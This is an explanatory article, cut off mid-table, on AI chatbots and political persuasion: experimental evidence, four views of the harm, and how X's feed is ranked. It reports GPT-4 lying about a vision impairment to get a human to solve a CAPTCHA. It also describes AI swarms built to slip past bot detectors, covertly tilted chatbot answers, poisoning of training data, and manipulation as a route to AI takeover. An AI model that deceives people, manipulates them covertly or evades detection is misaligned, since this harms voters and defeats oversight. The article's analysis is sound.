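# AI-Driven Persuasion and Trust in Online Political Discussion

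## Political persuasion by AI and how it is measured

Political persuasion by AI is the use of a conversational program to change people's political beliefs, their preferences for policies or candidates, or their political actions, such as voting. Older worries about politics online mostly concern the attention economy, the business of capturing people's time and selling access to it. Chatbots raise a different possibility because they can answer the objection a voter has just typed, while a leaflet or television advertisement gives everyone the same message.

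Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are large language models (LLMs) set up for conversation. An LLM is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language. Its developer shapes how it behaves through post-training, the training that follows the first pass over text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to post-training. Whoever runs the chatbot can also steer it with a system prompt, written instructions that accompany each conversation and that users do not normally see. A company could make its chatbot more partisan by changing either the post-training or the system prompt.

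An AI agent is an LLM with a goal and the means to act on it over many steps. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a guide for individual users, lists the usual additions to the LLM: memory, search engines and other external tools, and some capacity for reasoning. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that agents perceive their surroundings and learn from experience. In politics, a chatbot generally waits for a voter to ask about an issue such as a housing levy, while an agent instructed to raise support for the levy might run a social media account, look for people complaining about rent, write to them, keep notes on each and contact them again the following week. Such an account is an undisclosed AI account if it lets others take it for a human.

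### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion in the broad sense is changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them, and most of it is ordinary politics. Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that a bus levy would cost the average household $60 a year and pay for a night service, and names the budget document containing the figures. The voter can check these reasons and reject them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which bypasses that process.

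Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes it as intentional and covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. For example, a chatbot might learn from earlier conversations that a voter lives alone and sleeps badly, then bring up burglaries whenever she mentions the candidate it is meant to oppose. Its statements could all be true and still influence her through fear, regardless of the candidate's record on crime.

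Deception is deliberately causing a false belief. A chatbot deceives supporters of the levy if it tells them to vote on Thursday when the vote is on Tuesday.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how persuasion, manipulation and deception are related. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and deception as a special case of manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) warns against conflating manipulation with deception. It also criticizes the idea that manipulation always bypasses reason, since charm and peer pressure can be manipulative without obviously doing so.

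True statements can also mislead, and the definitions are harder to apply when they do. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a carbon tax, and it replies that petrol and heating will cost more and that a neighbouring country repealed a similar tax. The reply leaves out that the law returns the revenue to households and that most of them, including hers, would get back more than they pay. A line-by-line fact-check would find no errors, yet the voter now wrongly believes that the tax will make her poorer. If somebody designed the omission to produce that belief, the reply is deceptive even though every statement in it is true. If the chatbot has presented itself as an advocate, the reply is closer to a campaign leaflet, whose readers expect a one-sided case.

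It therefore matters whether the person knows the chatbot's purpose. Persuasion is overt when its aim is plain to the person and covert when its aim is hidden. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, identify selective emphasis as one way a company might shift its users' views unnoticed. They contrast it with an episode in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were easy to spot, but a slightly lopsided choice of sources is much harder to notice within a single conversation.

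Rapport is a person's sense of being liked, understood and on good terms with a conversation partner. It differs from personalisation, which means fitting a message to what is known about the recipient. A chatbot can tailor an argument to a voter's age and party without building rapport, or build rapport without any information about her. Rapport also differs from trust in what the chatbot tells her, since people can like a conversation partner and still doubt what they are told.

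### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from one study design. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues.

1. Participants rate how far they agree with statements on a political issue, on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers assign each participant at random to a treatment group or a control group.
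3. The treatment group talks with an LLM that has instructions to argue for a fixed position. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed between two and ten turns, and the average conversation ran to seven turns and nine minutes. The control group has no persuasive conversation; in some studies it gets a placebo, such as a chat about autumn.
4. Everybody rates the statements again.
5. The researchers compare the two groups' averages.

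The comparison needs random assignment because people who choose to argue with a chatbot about immigration differ from people who don't, and that difference alone might explain a later gap between their opinions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to ask about. The comparison also needs a control group because answers change even without the chatbot, as people think harder the second time or click carelessly.

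Take an invented case. The treated group moves from an average of 45 to 57, and the control group from 45 to 47. The treated group rose by 12 points, but 2 of those would have come without the conversation:

effect = (57 − 45) − (47 − 45) = 10 points

Both groups started at 45, so subtracting one final average from the other (57 − 47) gives the same answer. Hackenburg and colleagues define their effect as this difference in final averages.

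An effect of 10 points does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. The same averages can come from very different publics:

| Treated group | Before | After | Share crossing from below 50 to above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | half at 20, half at 70 | half at 32, half at 82 | 0% |
| Lukewarm | everyone at 45 | everyone at 57 | 100% |

In both rows, the average rises from 45 to 57. If everyone in the matching control groups rises by 2 points, none of them crosses the midpoint, and the effect is 10 points in both cases. Real samples fall somewhere between these extremes, and readers can't tell where from the average alone. Simon compares a shift of about this size to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

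### Units

Counting people who change sides requires a different outcome measure. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) measured agreement on a five-point scale, then recoded the answers on immigration as 1 for any support and 0 for opposition or indifference. An effect of 0.10 on that measure means that the share of supporters is ten percentage points higher in the treated group than in the control group. This is a net figure, because some people may have moved the other way. Researchers use "percentage points" for both points on an agreement scale and shares of people, so readers have to check which one a study measured.

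To compare results from different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers are spread. For example, a 10-point effect would be 0.4 SD if the SD were 25 points, but only 0.25 SD in a more divided public with an SD of 40.

Velez and colleagues report one result in all three ways. A single conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, moved opinion by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. When they recoded one of their questions as a yes-or-no vote, the shift was 21 percentage points. All three figures describe the effect of the same conversation, though 21 sounds much more alarming than 0.49.

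*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) gives a rough but useful rule for converting effects on votes from standard deviations (SD) to percentage points. In an evenly split two-way contest, 0.02 SD corresponds to one percentage point, so 0.36 SD would be 18 points.

Any estimate from a sample also has some error. Researchers usually show this error as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true effect. When the range includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, and the result is not statistically significant.

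### Survey experiments and field experiments

The design described above is a survey experiment, a randomised study in which paid participants receive the conversation or message being tested. A field experiment randomises some part of people's ordinary activity.

Kalla and Broockman ran experiments of the second kind with an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. The organisation first recruited voters by post into an online survey with dozens of questions on political, social and cultural matters, which kept the measurement separate from the later visit. Canvassers then delivered either a political message or a placebo. Both scripts opened the same way, so that the researchers knew who had come to the door in each group. Afterwards the organisation invited all of those people to follow-up surveys, in some cases close to election day. Other field experiments do not use surveys.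 Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested advertisements that drew more than 1.1 million impressions and found a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote, which they measured by precinct.

A survey experiment estimates how far a conversation moves the people who have it, and paying participants ensures that they do. A field experiment estimates the effect of trying to persuade people, many of whom are out, busy or uninterested, so it matters whose opinions the average covers. If canvassers find half of the voters on their list at home and move those voters by 4 points, the average effect across the whole list is 2 points. Kalla and Broockman use the effect on people reached where the data allow, which makes their low figures more striking.

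They also offer reasons why survey experiments tend to find more persuasion. Most take place away from elections and measure opinion immediately, before the other side has replied. Most also measure opinions on issues, which behave differently from the choice of a candidate. Velez and colleagues tested both a paid conversation and eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday use within one sample, and the paid conversation moved opinion about ten times as much.

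### What advertisements and canvassers achieve

An effect size means little without a comparison, and political science has two standard benchmarks. The one for advertising is *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020), which tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 survey experiments with 34,000 people. The experiments ran week by week during the campaign. Some participants watched campaign advertisements, while the control group watched a car insurance advertisement. The effects varied little by party, timing, tone or sponsor.

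Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 existing field experiments on campaign contact and added nine studies of their own. Their best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in a general election is zero. They estimate from the existing studies that contact in the last two months before an election persuades about 1 voter in 800, or 1 in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

| Method | Outcome | Average effect |
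|---|---|---|
| One presidential advertisement (Coppock and colleagues) | Favourability, 1 to 5 | 0.05 points |
| One presidential advertisement (Coppock and colleagues) | Vote choice | 0.7 percentage points, not significant |
| Canvassing or phone calls, last two months of a general election (Kalla and Broockman) | Vote choice | 0.58 percentage points (95% interval −0.50 to 1.66) |
| Mail, television and online advertisements, same period (Kalla and Broockman) | Vote choice | 0.28 percentage points (−0.27 to 0.83) |
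| Campaign contact on ballot measures (Kalla and Broockman) | Vote choice | 3.23 percentage points (1.44 to 5.03) |

Kalla and Broockman think persuasion is more effective on ballot measures, where citizens vote directly on a policy, because the options don't carry party labels. Timing also matters. In Ohio in 2016, canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 SD, or about 6 percentage points by their conversion. Near election day, the increase was no longer detectable among the same voters.

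The advertising figures measure the effect of one extra advertisement in a campaign that broadcast hundreds of thousands, and the whole campaign may well have a larger effect. Estimates from single experiments also vary widely around the average. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* reports a largest positive estimate from any one week of 0.43 points on the favourability scale, almost nine times the average, so a reader who saw only that week's result would think advertisements were very persuasive.

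*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) points out that conversations with AI have moved people further in controlled studies than these benchmarks. But a chatbot's effect on opinion about an issue should not be compared with an advertisement's effect on a presidential vote. Chen and colleagues showed paid participants a conventional campaign video, made without AI and 30 to 60 seconds long, in favour of in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Support for the policy was 13.5 percentage points higher than in the placebo group, about nineteen times the 0.7-point effect that Coppock and colleagues found for vote choice.

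## Four views of what AI does to political opinion and discussion

Researchers largely agree that a chatbot can change what a paid participant thinks about a policy. They disagree about what gives the chatbot its influence and how much influence it has outside a study. Some also think the worst harm is what hidden AI accounts do to the discussion itself, rather than any change in people's opinions of a policy.

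These disagreements have produced four views, which focus respectively on the relationship between a person and a chatbot, the information the chatbot supplies, the difficulty of reaching people at all, and the damage to shared discussion. A person can hold several of them. David Rand and Christopher Summerfield, for instance, worked on both the 19-LLM experiments that support the information view and the 2026 *Science* article that warns about damage to shared discussion.

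### Relationship

The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries that people will come to care about chatbots and vote accordingly. Harari (2024), in *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, an essay for the New York Times, argues roughly as follows:

1. Democracy is a conversation, so it depends on the technology that carries the conversation. Large democracies became possible only with newspapers, the telegraph and radio.
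2. For two decades, social media algorithms competed for attention. They found by trial and error that greed, hate and fear keep people looking at the screen, and they promoted content that pressed those buttons. They could produce little content themselves and could not hold an intimate conversation.
3. Generative AI can hold one, with millions of people at once.
4. It needs no feelings to do so. It only has to make people feel attached to it, which Harari calls "fake intimacy".
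5. An intimate friend can sway people's opinions in a way that mass media cannot.
6. Whoever runs such programs can therefore use the attachment to win votes, sell products or spread beliefs.

The argument depends most on the fifth step, which assumes that a simulated friend has as much influence as a real one. People listen to friends partly because friends know them, but also because friends usually wish them well and could lose the friendship by lying. A chatbot has nothing comparable to lose. People might enjoy a chatbot's company every evening, as they enjoy a radio host's, without changing how they vote.

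Harari supports the step with two cases. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that LaMDA, the chatbot he was working on, was conscious and afraid of being turned off. He went public, and Google fired him. Harari thinks Lemoine was probably wrong about LaMDA, and finds it more interesting that he was willing to lose his job over this belief. In the other case, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021 to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had exchanged 5,280 messages with Sarai, his chatbot girlfriend on the app Replika, and Sarai had called his plan "very wise".

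Neither case involves a chatbot changing somebody's political opinions. Lemoine acted on a belief about LaMDA's moral status, and nobody had set LaMDA the task of recruiting him. Chail brought the idea of killing the queen to Sarai himself, as Harari acknowledges, and apparently had mental difficulties before they "met". But the cases do suggest that chatbots may strongly affect a few people. Harari expects much of the danger to come from programs that identify and exploit existing mental conditions. An average would hide this. If a chatbot moved one isolated person in a hundred by 50 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be half a point.

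He also describes a test in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had to get past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. It hired a human through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle for it. Harari concludes that GPT-4 has the equivalent of a "theory of mind", an ability to work out how things look to someone else. The episode is good evidence that an LLM can deceive a stranger to achieve a goal, but it is little evidence about intimacy, since the two had barely spoken.

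Another of Harari's arguments does not depend on people becoming attached to chatbots. Plenty of people who would never befriend a chatbot will still argue about abortion or climate change with accounts they think are human. He writes that debating a hidden bot wastes their time, because a propaganda bot can't be persuaded, and that the more they say, the more material the bot has for sharpening its case.

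Suppose a tenant spends an evening defending a rent cap against Dana, an account that a landlords' association set up to oppose the cap. The tenant posts a study of rents in another city. Dana thanks her and calls the study interesting but keeps arguing against the cap, because nothing the tenant writes can change the association's instructions. During the exchange, the tenant mentions that her rent has gone up by $300 and that she doubts developers ever build anything cheap. Dana's next message describes a cheap block of flats built across town after the council there dropped its cap.

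The first loss is real but smaller than it looks, because human opponents online rarely change their minds either. In a public thread, the tenant may also persuade people who are only reading. But if Dana were human, she might have come away less sure of her view or repeated the tenant's point to a colleague.

The second loss depends on what kind of disclosure helps a persuader. Fitting messages to people's demographics and general attitudes has added little in experiments, which is evidence against the idea that a bot needs to profile people before trying to persuade them. But the tenant's doubt about developers is more useful than her age or party, because Dana can use it to choose which objection to answer next. A bot can exploit that doubt within a single conversation and then discard it.

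The first loss also occurs only if the person doesn't know they are talking to a bot. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies of everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they thought it could not change its position, and were persuaded more. Knowing that Dana is a bot might therefore keep the tenant from losing her evening but also make her easier to persuade.

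Harari's view has not softened since 2024. The headline of Jiménez Barca's interview with him for El País, *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), comes from his remark that AI could be "a great manipulative psychopath". He also does not expect studies to settle the matter. In a public discussion that the Center for Humane Technology published as *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024), he said that companies can show a system to be safe only in a narrow sense, because nobody can test in a laboratory what happens once millions of people, political parties and armies have it. This is a fair warning about experiments with reassuring results, and it applies equally to experiments with alarming ones.

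### Information

Kobi Hackenburg, David Rand, Thomas Costello and their colleagues have a plainer explanation, in which the chatbot wins because it has more to say. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, trace AI's advantage over expert human persuaders to its ability to deploy more information, faster. The reasoning behind the view goes like this:

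1. People hold many political opinions without having heard most of the relevant facts and arguments, so new ones can change their minds.
2. An LLM can find the claims that bear on a particular objection and set them out within seconds. A human expert recalls fewer of them and types more slowly.
3. Chatbots become more persuasive as their claim density rises, that is, as they make more fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Fitting the message to the person adds much less.
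4. If researchers hold the chatbot to a human's output, its lead over well-prepared human experts disappears.
5. AI's advantage therefore comes mainly from the amount of relevant information it can deliver, and owes little to knowing people or being liked by them.

In this view, Dana would do almost as well without any information about who the tenant was, if it could draw on everything published about rent control.

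The argument depends mostly on the third premise, specifically on the assumption that the claims themselves persuade people. But a reply with twelve figures also looks learned, and a reader who checks none of them may be persuaded because there are so many. Capping the length of the chatbot's replies does not show which explanation is right, since a shorter reply both contains less information and looks less expert. A voter who is persuaded by the number of figures has not really used any of them as reasons, which brings the chatbot's influence closer to manipulation.

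Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means roughly "AI persuades by drowning you, not by understanding you", objects that the experiments do not separate correcting a factual error from changing a value judgment. Budget tables can show whether a bus levy costs the average household $60 a year, but they cannot settle whether a night bus is worth $60, which depends partly on what people owe to their neighbours who work nights. The information view ought to predict larger effects on questions of fact than on questions of value.

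People who accept the view disagree about whether it is good news. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, is pleased that people respond to facts, since they might have responded mainly to flattery or fear. Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand used conversations with GPT-4 to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, which is the sort of application an optimist has in mind. A voter who asks a chatbot about a pension reform could learn more from it than any campaign would have told her.

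Pessimists point out that a claim can help persuade people without being true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the methods that made their LLMs more persuasive also made them less accurate, which counts against the optimistic view. Stafford considers the possibility that everyone will use LLMs to find, twist or invent convenient facts until facts lose their value. He thinks some of this happens already, but doubts it will go that far. He thinks people will come to trust chatbots less if chatbots give them many invented facts, and that pessimists wrongly assume trust would stay the same while reliability collapsed.

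His answer works better against made-up claims than against a one-sided choice of true ones. People stop trusting a source when they catch it saying something false, and they can catch a false statistic. When a chatbot's claims are true but one-sided, as in the reply about the carbon tax, people have no falsehood to notice and so no particular reason to trust it less the next time. *Believe Me*, an essay about journalism by Restructured News, makes a similar point about news articles, which can be factual without being fair.

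Stafford's corrective also has a drawback. People who have learned to distrust chatbots may not distinguish between them, and could stop listening even to one that has always told the truth.

### Limited reach

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, and the writer Karthik Tadepalli accept the experimental results and deny that they carry over. Persuasiveness, Simon writes, is the "easy" part. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the conditions of the studies "easy-mode persuasion". Put together, their case has six steps:

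1. Participants in studies sign up for a conversation and give it their attention. The study skips the stage at which most political messages fail.
2. People who volunteer for this probably do not hold the beliefs in question very strongly, and they treat the chatbot as a trusted source by default.
3. In ordinary life a persuader first has to win attention from people who did not ask for a conversation. Shifting a view that somebody already holds is, in Simon's opinion, harder still.
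4. Being good at argument does not make a persuader good at getting a hearing.
5. Campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same models and have every reason to. If the results carried over, their effects would show in elections and on social media.
6. No such effects have appeared.

A hypothetical campaign shows how strict the limit can be. Its chatbot texts 100,000 voters. Two per cent reply, and a quarter of those, 500 people, stay for a proper conversation. If the conversation raises support among them by ten percentage points, the campaign gains 50 votes, or 0.05 points across its list. Converting all 500 would gain it half a point. Past a certain level of persuasiveness, the campaign would therefore gain more by improving its opening message than by improving its arguments.

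Cost estimates suggest the same thing. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The LLM's arguments cost almost nothing to produce, but the total cost falls by only a quarter to a half, presumably because reaching voters still costs money.

The case looks weakest where people come to the chatbot themselves, since nobody needs to win the attention of a voter who asks one what a ballot measure would do. Huxiu's commentary raises the concern that if a few AI services become the single gateway to search, shopping and political information, even small effects per conversation could give their owners great power, because the conversations are so frequent. It adds that each new medium has set off similar fears, which were usually exaggerated. Tadepalli deliberately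 excludes part of this problem, an AI that controls a platform's recommendations, and limits his claim to the direct communication of information and opinions, which is the kind of persuasion the studies measure.

Velez and colleagues provide some evidence on the gap he leaves. They exposed people to covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use. These people were already giving the chatbot their attention, yet their opinions moved far less than in a paid conversation. This favours Simon and Tadepalli, though it also suggests that attention in the narrow sense may not be the only bottleneck, since someone who asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe is focused on the recipe rather than on any political message.

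The fifth and sixth steps deserve more caution, because the absence of visible effects is decent evidence against the strongest claims about AI persuasion but weak evidence against modest ones. These steps would reveal a technology that openly swung elections, but they would be less likely to detect a company that slightly tilted its chatbot's answers, or two campaigns whose efforts cancelled each other out.

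The argument has persuaded even Linch, a writer for the research organisation Forethought who is among the people most worried about where AI persuasion is heading. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and places current systems somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense.

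If Simon is right, the bottlenecks also limit the good chatbots could do. People deep in a conspiracy theory don't tend to seek correction from a chatbot, so Stafford's better-informed public would take longer to emerge too.

### Damage to shared discussion

A fourth group of researchers thinks that counting how many people change their minds misses much of the harm. Their main statement is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a *Science* article by 22 authors from computer science, psychology, political science and other fields.

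Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a shared goal. The agents vary what they post and how they sound, adapt to the responses they get, can work across several platforms and need little human supervision. The article compares the swarm to a "coordinated social organism" and older networks, whose bots mostly repeated one another, to a megaphone. Detectors caught the older networks by looking for accounts whose behaviour was too similar to be a coincidence, and a swarm can avoid that similarity.

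A swarm built to discredit a city's election office might run its accounts for months before mentioning elections. One would post about a local football club and another about childcare. The swarm could test thousands of small variations in wording and spread the ones that drew replies among its accounts. In the week before a vote, accounts posing as residents of different parts of the city would begin to mention problems with the count.

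The argument from here to democratic harm runs:

1. People update their opinions on what others around them seem to think, more than on evidence.
2. Agreement among many people is informative only if they reached their judgments independently.
3. A swarm can supply thousands of voices that look independent, each fitted to its community, at low cost.
4. Its operator can therefore make a view look widespread, even across political divides, when hardly anyone holds it.
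5. When people realise that much of what they read may come from AI, they start to doubt real people too. Some go quiet or move to closed groups.
6. Public discussion can therefore suffer even if no single post changes anyone's mind.

The second premise has some simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose a voter thinks there is a one in five chance that the count has gone wrong, which is odds of 1 to 4. She regards a neighbour's complaint as weak evidence, 1.5 times as likely if something is wrong as if nothing is. If ten neighbours complain independently, she should multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times over:

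odds = (1/4) × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 14 to 1, or a probability of about 94%

If one operator wrote all ten complaints, they are worth at most one:

odds = (1/4) × 1.5 = 0.375 to 1, or about 27%

The voter reasons correctly in both cases, and reaches a badly wrong conclusion in the first only because she has miscounted her neighbours. The ten complaints didn't have to be eloquent, or even false, to mislead her. CASA's *AI swarms could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy*, a summary from a German research centre for computer security, identifies this illusion that "everyone is saying this" as the central risk.

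However, the voter has changed her mind. Faked consensus persuades people through numbers instead of arguments, so the fourth premise does not show that swarms do harm without persuading people. If the limited-reach view is right, hardly anyone reads the ten accounts, so hardly anyone makes the miscount. Schroeder and colleagues note that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran human-operated accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI removes the limits of cost and pace that held such operations back. This is plausible, but removing those limits does not by itself give a fake account an audience.

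The distinctive claim, that discussion suffers even where opinions don't change, therefore rests mainly on the fifth premise. Schroeder and colleagues have a stronger case for this premise. Some operators may welcome exposure, because news of a swarm spreads doubt as effectively as the swarm itself. People then accuse one another of being bots, and some will do so deliberately to discredit a human opponent. Schroeder and colleagues call the result "epistemic vertigo". Users looking for something to trust may rely on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, so celebrities and politicians gain attention at the expense of ordinary participants.

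Harassment is an even clearer example, because it can succeed without any reader believing the abuse. Thousands of accounts could abuse a journalist or a local official in what looks like a spontaneous wave of public anger, and keep adjusting to the target's replies. The official may resign before anyone works out who was behind it.

Another route, which connects to the information view, is to flood the web with fabricated articles aimed at the crawlers that gather training data for LLMs. Schroeder and colleagues see signs of this in the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which spreads copies of articles over hundreds of websites that few people visit. A chatbot trained on these articles could repeat their claims coherently to someone who would never have opened one of the sites, so the operators would not need to attract readers themselves.

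The two halves of the argument need opposite conditions, since faked consensus works only while people believe the accounts are human, and trust falls when they stop believing it. Both effects can happen at once, to different people or on different platforms. But the combination makes the view hard to test, because a worried researcher can interpret high trust as a sign that the swarms remain hidden and falling trust as a sign that the damage has begun. To test the view fairly, researchers have to state in advance which of the two effects they expect, and where.

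Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional. They mention growing scepticism towards unverified content and renewed demand for accountable journalism as trends in the other direction, and note that a move to private groups can improve the tone of discussion even as it reduces contact between opponents. Platforms also have a motive to step in, because they lose money if users leave in disgust. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to keep fake accounts to a number that users will tolerate, not to eliminate them.

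Harari takes this view as well as the relationship view. At the event that the Center for Humane Technology published, he asked the audience to picture democracy as a group of people standing in a circle and talking. Robots then join the circle and speak loudly, persuasively and emotionally, and nobody can tell them from the people. He compared such fake humans to fake money, which would bring down the financial system if governments let it circulate. The comparison illustrates the fifth premise, because a forged banknote gives shopkeepers a reason to distrust real ones, which harms people who never handle the forgery.

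### Concern about future systems

All four views describe systems that exist or could soon exist. Linch's main worry is about later ones. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, sets out a case in five steps:

1. AI's ability to persuade is well within the human range today.
2. It can go significantly beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so in the near future.
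3. Superhuman manipulation is a key capability in many of the earliest and likeliest routes to AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control at humans' expense.
4. Even without a takeover, persuasion at or above the level of the best humans could be catastrophic. It could spread false beliefs while societies are deciding how to handle very capable AI, or fix preferences that people would have given up on better reflection.
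5. People should therefore do much more to reduce and counteract it.

Linch uses "superhuman" to mean substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai, China's first premier, at diplomacy. This does not require hypnosis or an irresistible argument. Linch also uses "persuasion" much more broadly than the experiments do, to cover changing what people want, feel and pay attention to, building relationships and movements, and changing what people think others will do. For example, a general who wrongly believes that all the other generals support a coup may join it, and so help to make the belief true.

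The argument depends on the second premise, which present evidence can't establish. The experiments in which AI beats experts test short text conversations, a small part of what Linch means by persuasion. Tadepalli thinks the gap between those experiments and the world suggests that progress on tasks with a checkable result may not extend to vaguer ones. Linch similarly observes that sales, marketing and other trades that depend on persuasion have adopted LLMs at about the normal rate for office work, while software engineers, whose tasks AI often does at a professional level, have adopted them much faster.

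On the other side, little about the premise is far-fetched. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. The limited-reach view is also a weaker objection under Linch's broad definition, because a system that was superhuman in that sense would be better than any human at winning attention. It would already have solved the problem that, according to Simon and Tadepalli, holds today's chatbots back. Simon and Tadepalli could be right about 2026 even if Linch is right about some later year. Linch has since become somewhat less confident that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI research is fully automated.

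*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how such a system might persuade people without out-arguing them. The system could target a politician's allies, constituents and social media as well as the politician, so refusing to talk to it would be no protection. The essay also questions the hope that truth will win out, because people have a poor record of changing their minds when many trusted or clever people around them believe something. This directly challenges Stafford, who relies on people noticing when their sources become unreliable. A second AI arguing the other side might not help much either, since it may be badly placed to catch the first one's lies.

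*Risks from AI persuasion* describes the most extreme version of this worry. Ideologies have always lost followers and changed as people passed them on, but persuasive AI could prevent both. The ideologies that spread most aggressively would then gain influence, and parents who feared a rival's AI would have good reason to keep their children away from outside ideas. In the extreme case, society would split into isolated ideological groups or settle into lasting authoritarian rule. This is speculation about a very different world, and the present experiments provide no direct evidence about it.

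### Where the views part

The information view explains why chatbots persuade the people who talk to them, and the limited-reach view concerns how many people do, so the two are easy to combine. The relationship and information views conflict more sharply because they explain the same persuasion differently. An experiment that varies a chatbot's warmth while holding its claims constant can help decide between them.

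| Question | Relationship | Information | Limited reach | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does conversation differ from a feed? | Yes, it creates attachment | Yes, it answers each objection with relevant claims | Only for people willing to talk | Both can carry fake agreement |
| How far does AI move opinions? | Furthest in long relationships and among vulnerable people | Furthest where it can offer many new facts | Far in paid studies, little elsewhere | Beliefs about what others think may move most |
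| Does rapport add anything? | Yes, a great deal | Little beyond the information | Only if it wins attention | It helps fake accounts settle into communities |
| Does it matter whether the claims are true? | Less than who makes them | Yes, it decides whether citizens end up better informed | Less, if few people hear them | True claims can still fake a majority |
| How common is persuasion outside studies? | More common as people grow attached to chatbots | As common as detailed political conversations with chatbots | Rare | A poor measure of the harm |
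| What do hidden AI accounts do? | Waste people's effort and exploit what they disclose | Persuade about as well as open ones with the same facts | Mostly go unread | Reduce trust in real people |

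## How a conversational agent differs from an attention-driven feed

In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon observed that information uses up the attention of its recipients, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Newspapers and broadcasters had long profited from this scarcity by selling their audience's attention to advertisers. But an editor could print only one front page, and had to guess which stories people finished. A social media company can record what each user stops to look at and rearrange that person's next screen to suit. It has a strong incentive to do this well because it can show more advertisements to people who stay longer.

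Twitter, now X, showed people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, until it introduced a ranking algorithm in 2016. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited several thousand active users in 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. X still offered the chronological feed as an option then, but about three quarters of the participants were using the ranked feed, which was the default.

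### How ranking works

X (2026) explains the ranking of its "For You" feed in a document that accompanies the code. In outline:

1. The system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, along with posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before.
2. It removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.
3. For each remaining post, a model predicts the chance that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, block its author, report it and so on.
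4. The system multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights.
5. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, sorts the posts by score and shows the highest.

The fourth step is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted chance of action)

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. The weight on reports is so large because reports are rare. Any one reader is very unlikely to report even an obnoxious post, so with a small weight, the chance of a report would barely affect the sum.

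Take a voter called Ruth, whose city will soon vote on closing its main shopping street to cars. Ruth drives her mother there every week and hasn't made up her mind. Two posts compete for the top of her feed. In one, the council shows a map of the replacement parking. In the other, a cyclist calls people who drive to the shops lazy. The weights below are the blogger's, and the chances are invented:

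| Action | Weight | Parking map | Cyclist's insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% chance, adds 0.050 | 1% chance, adds 0.005 |
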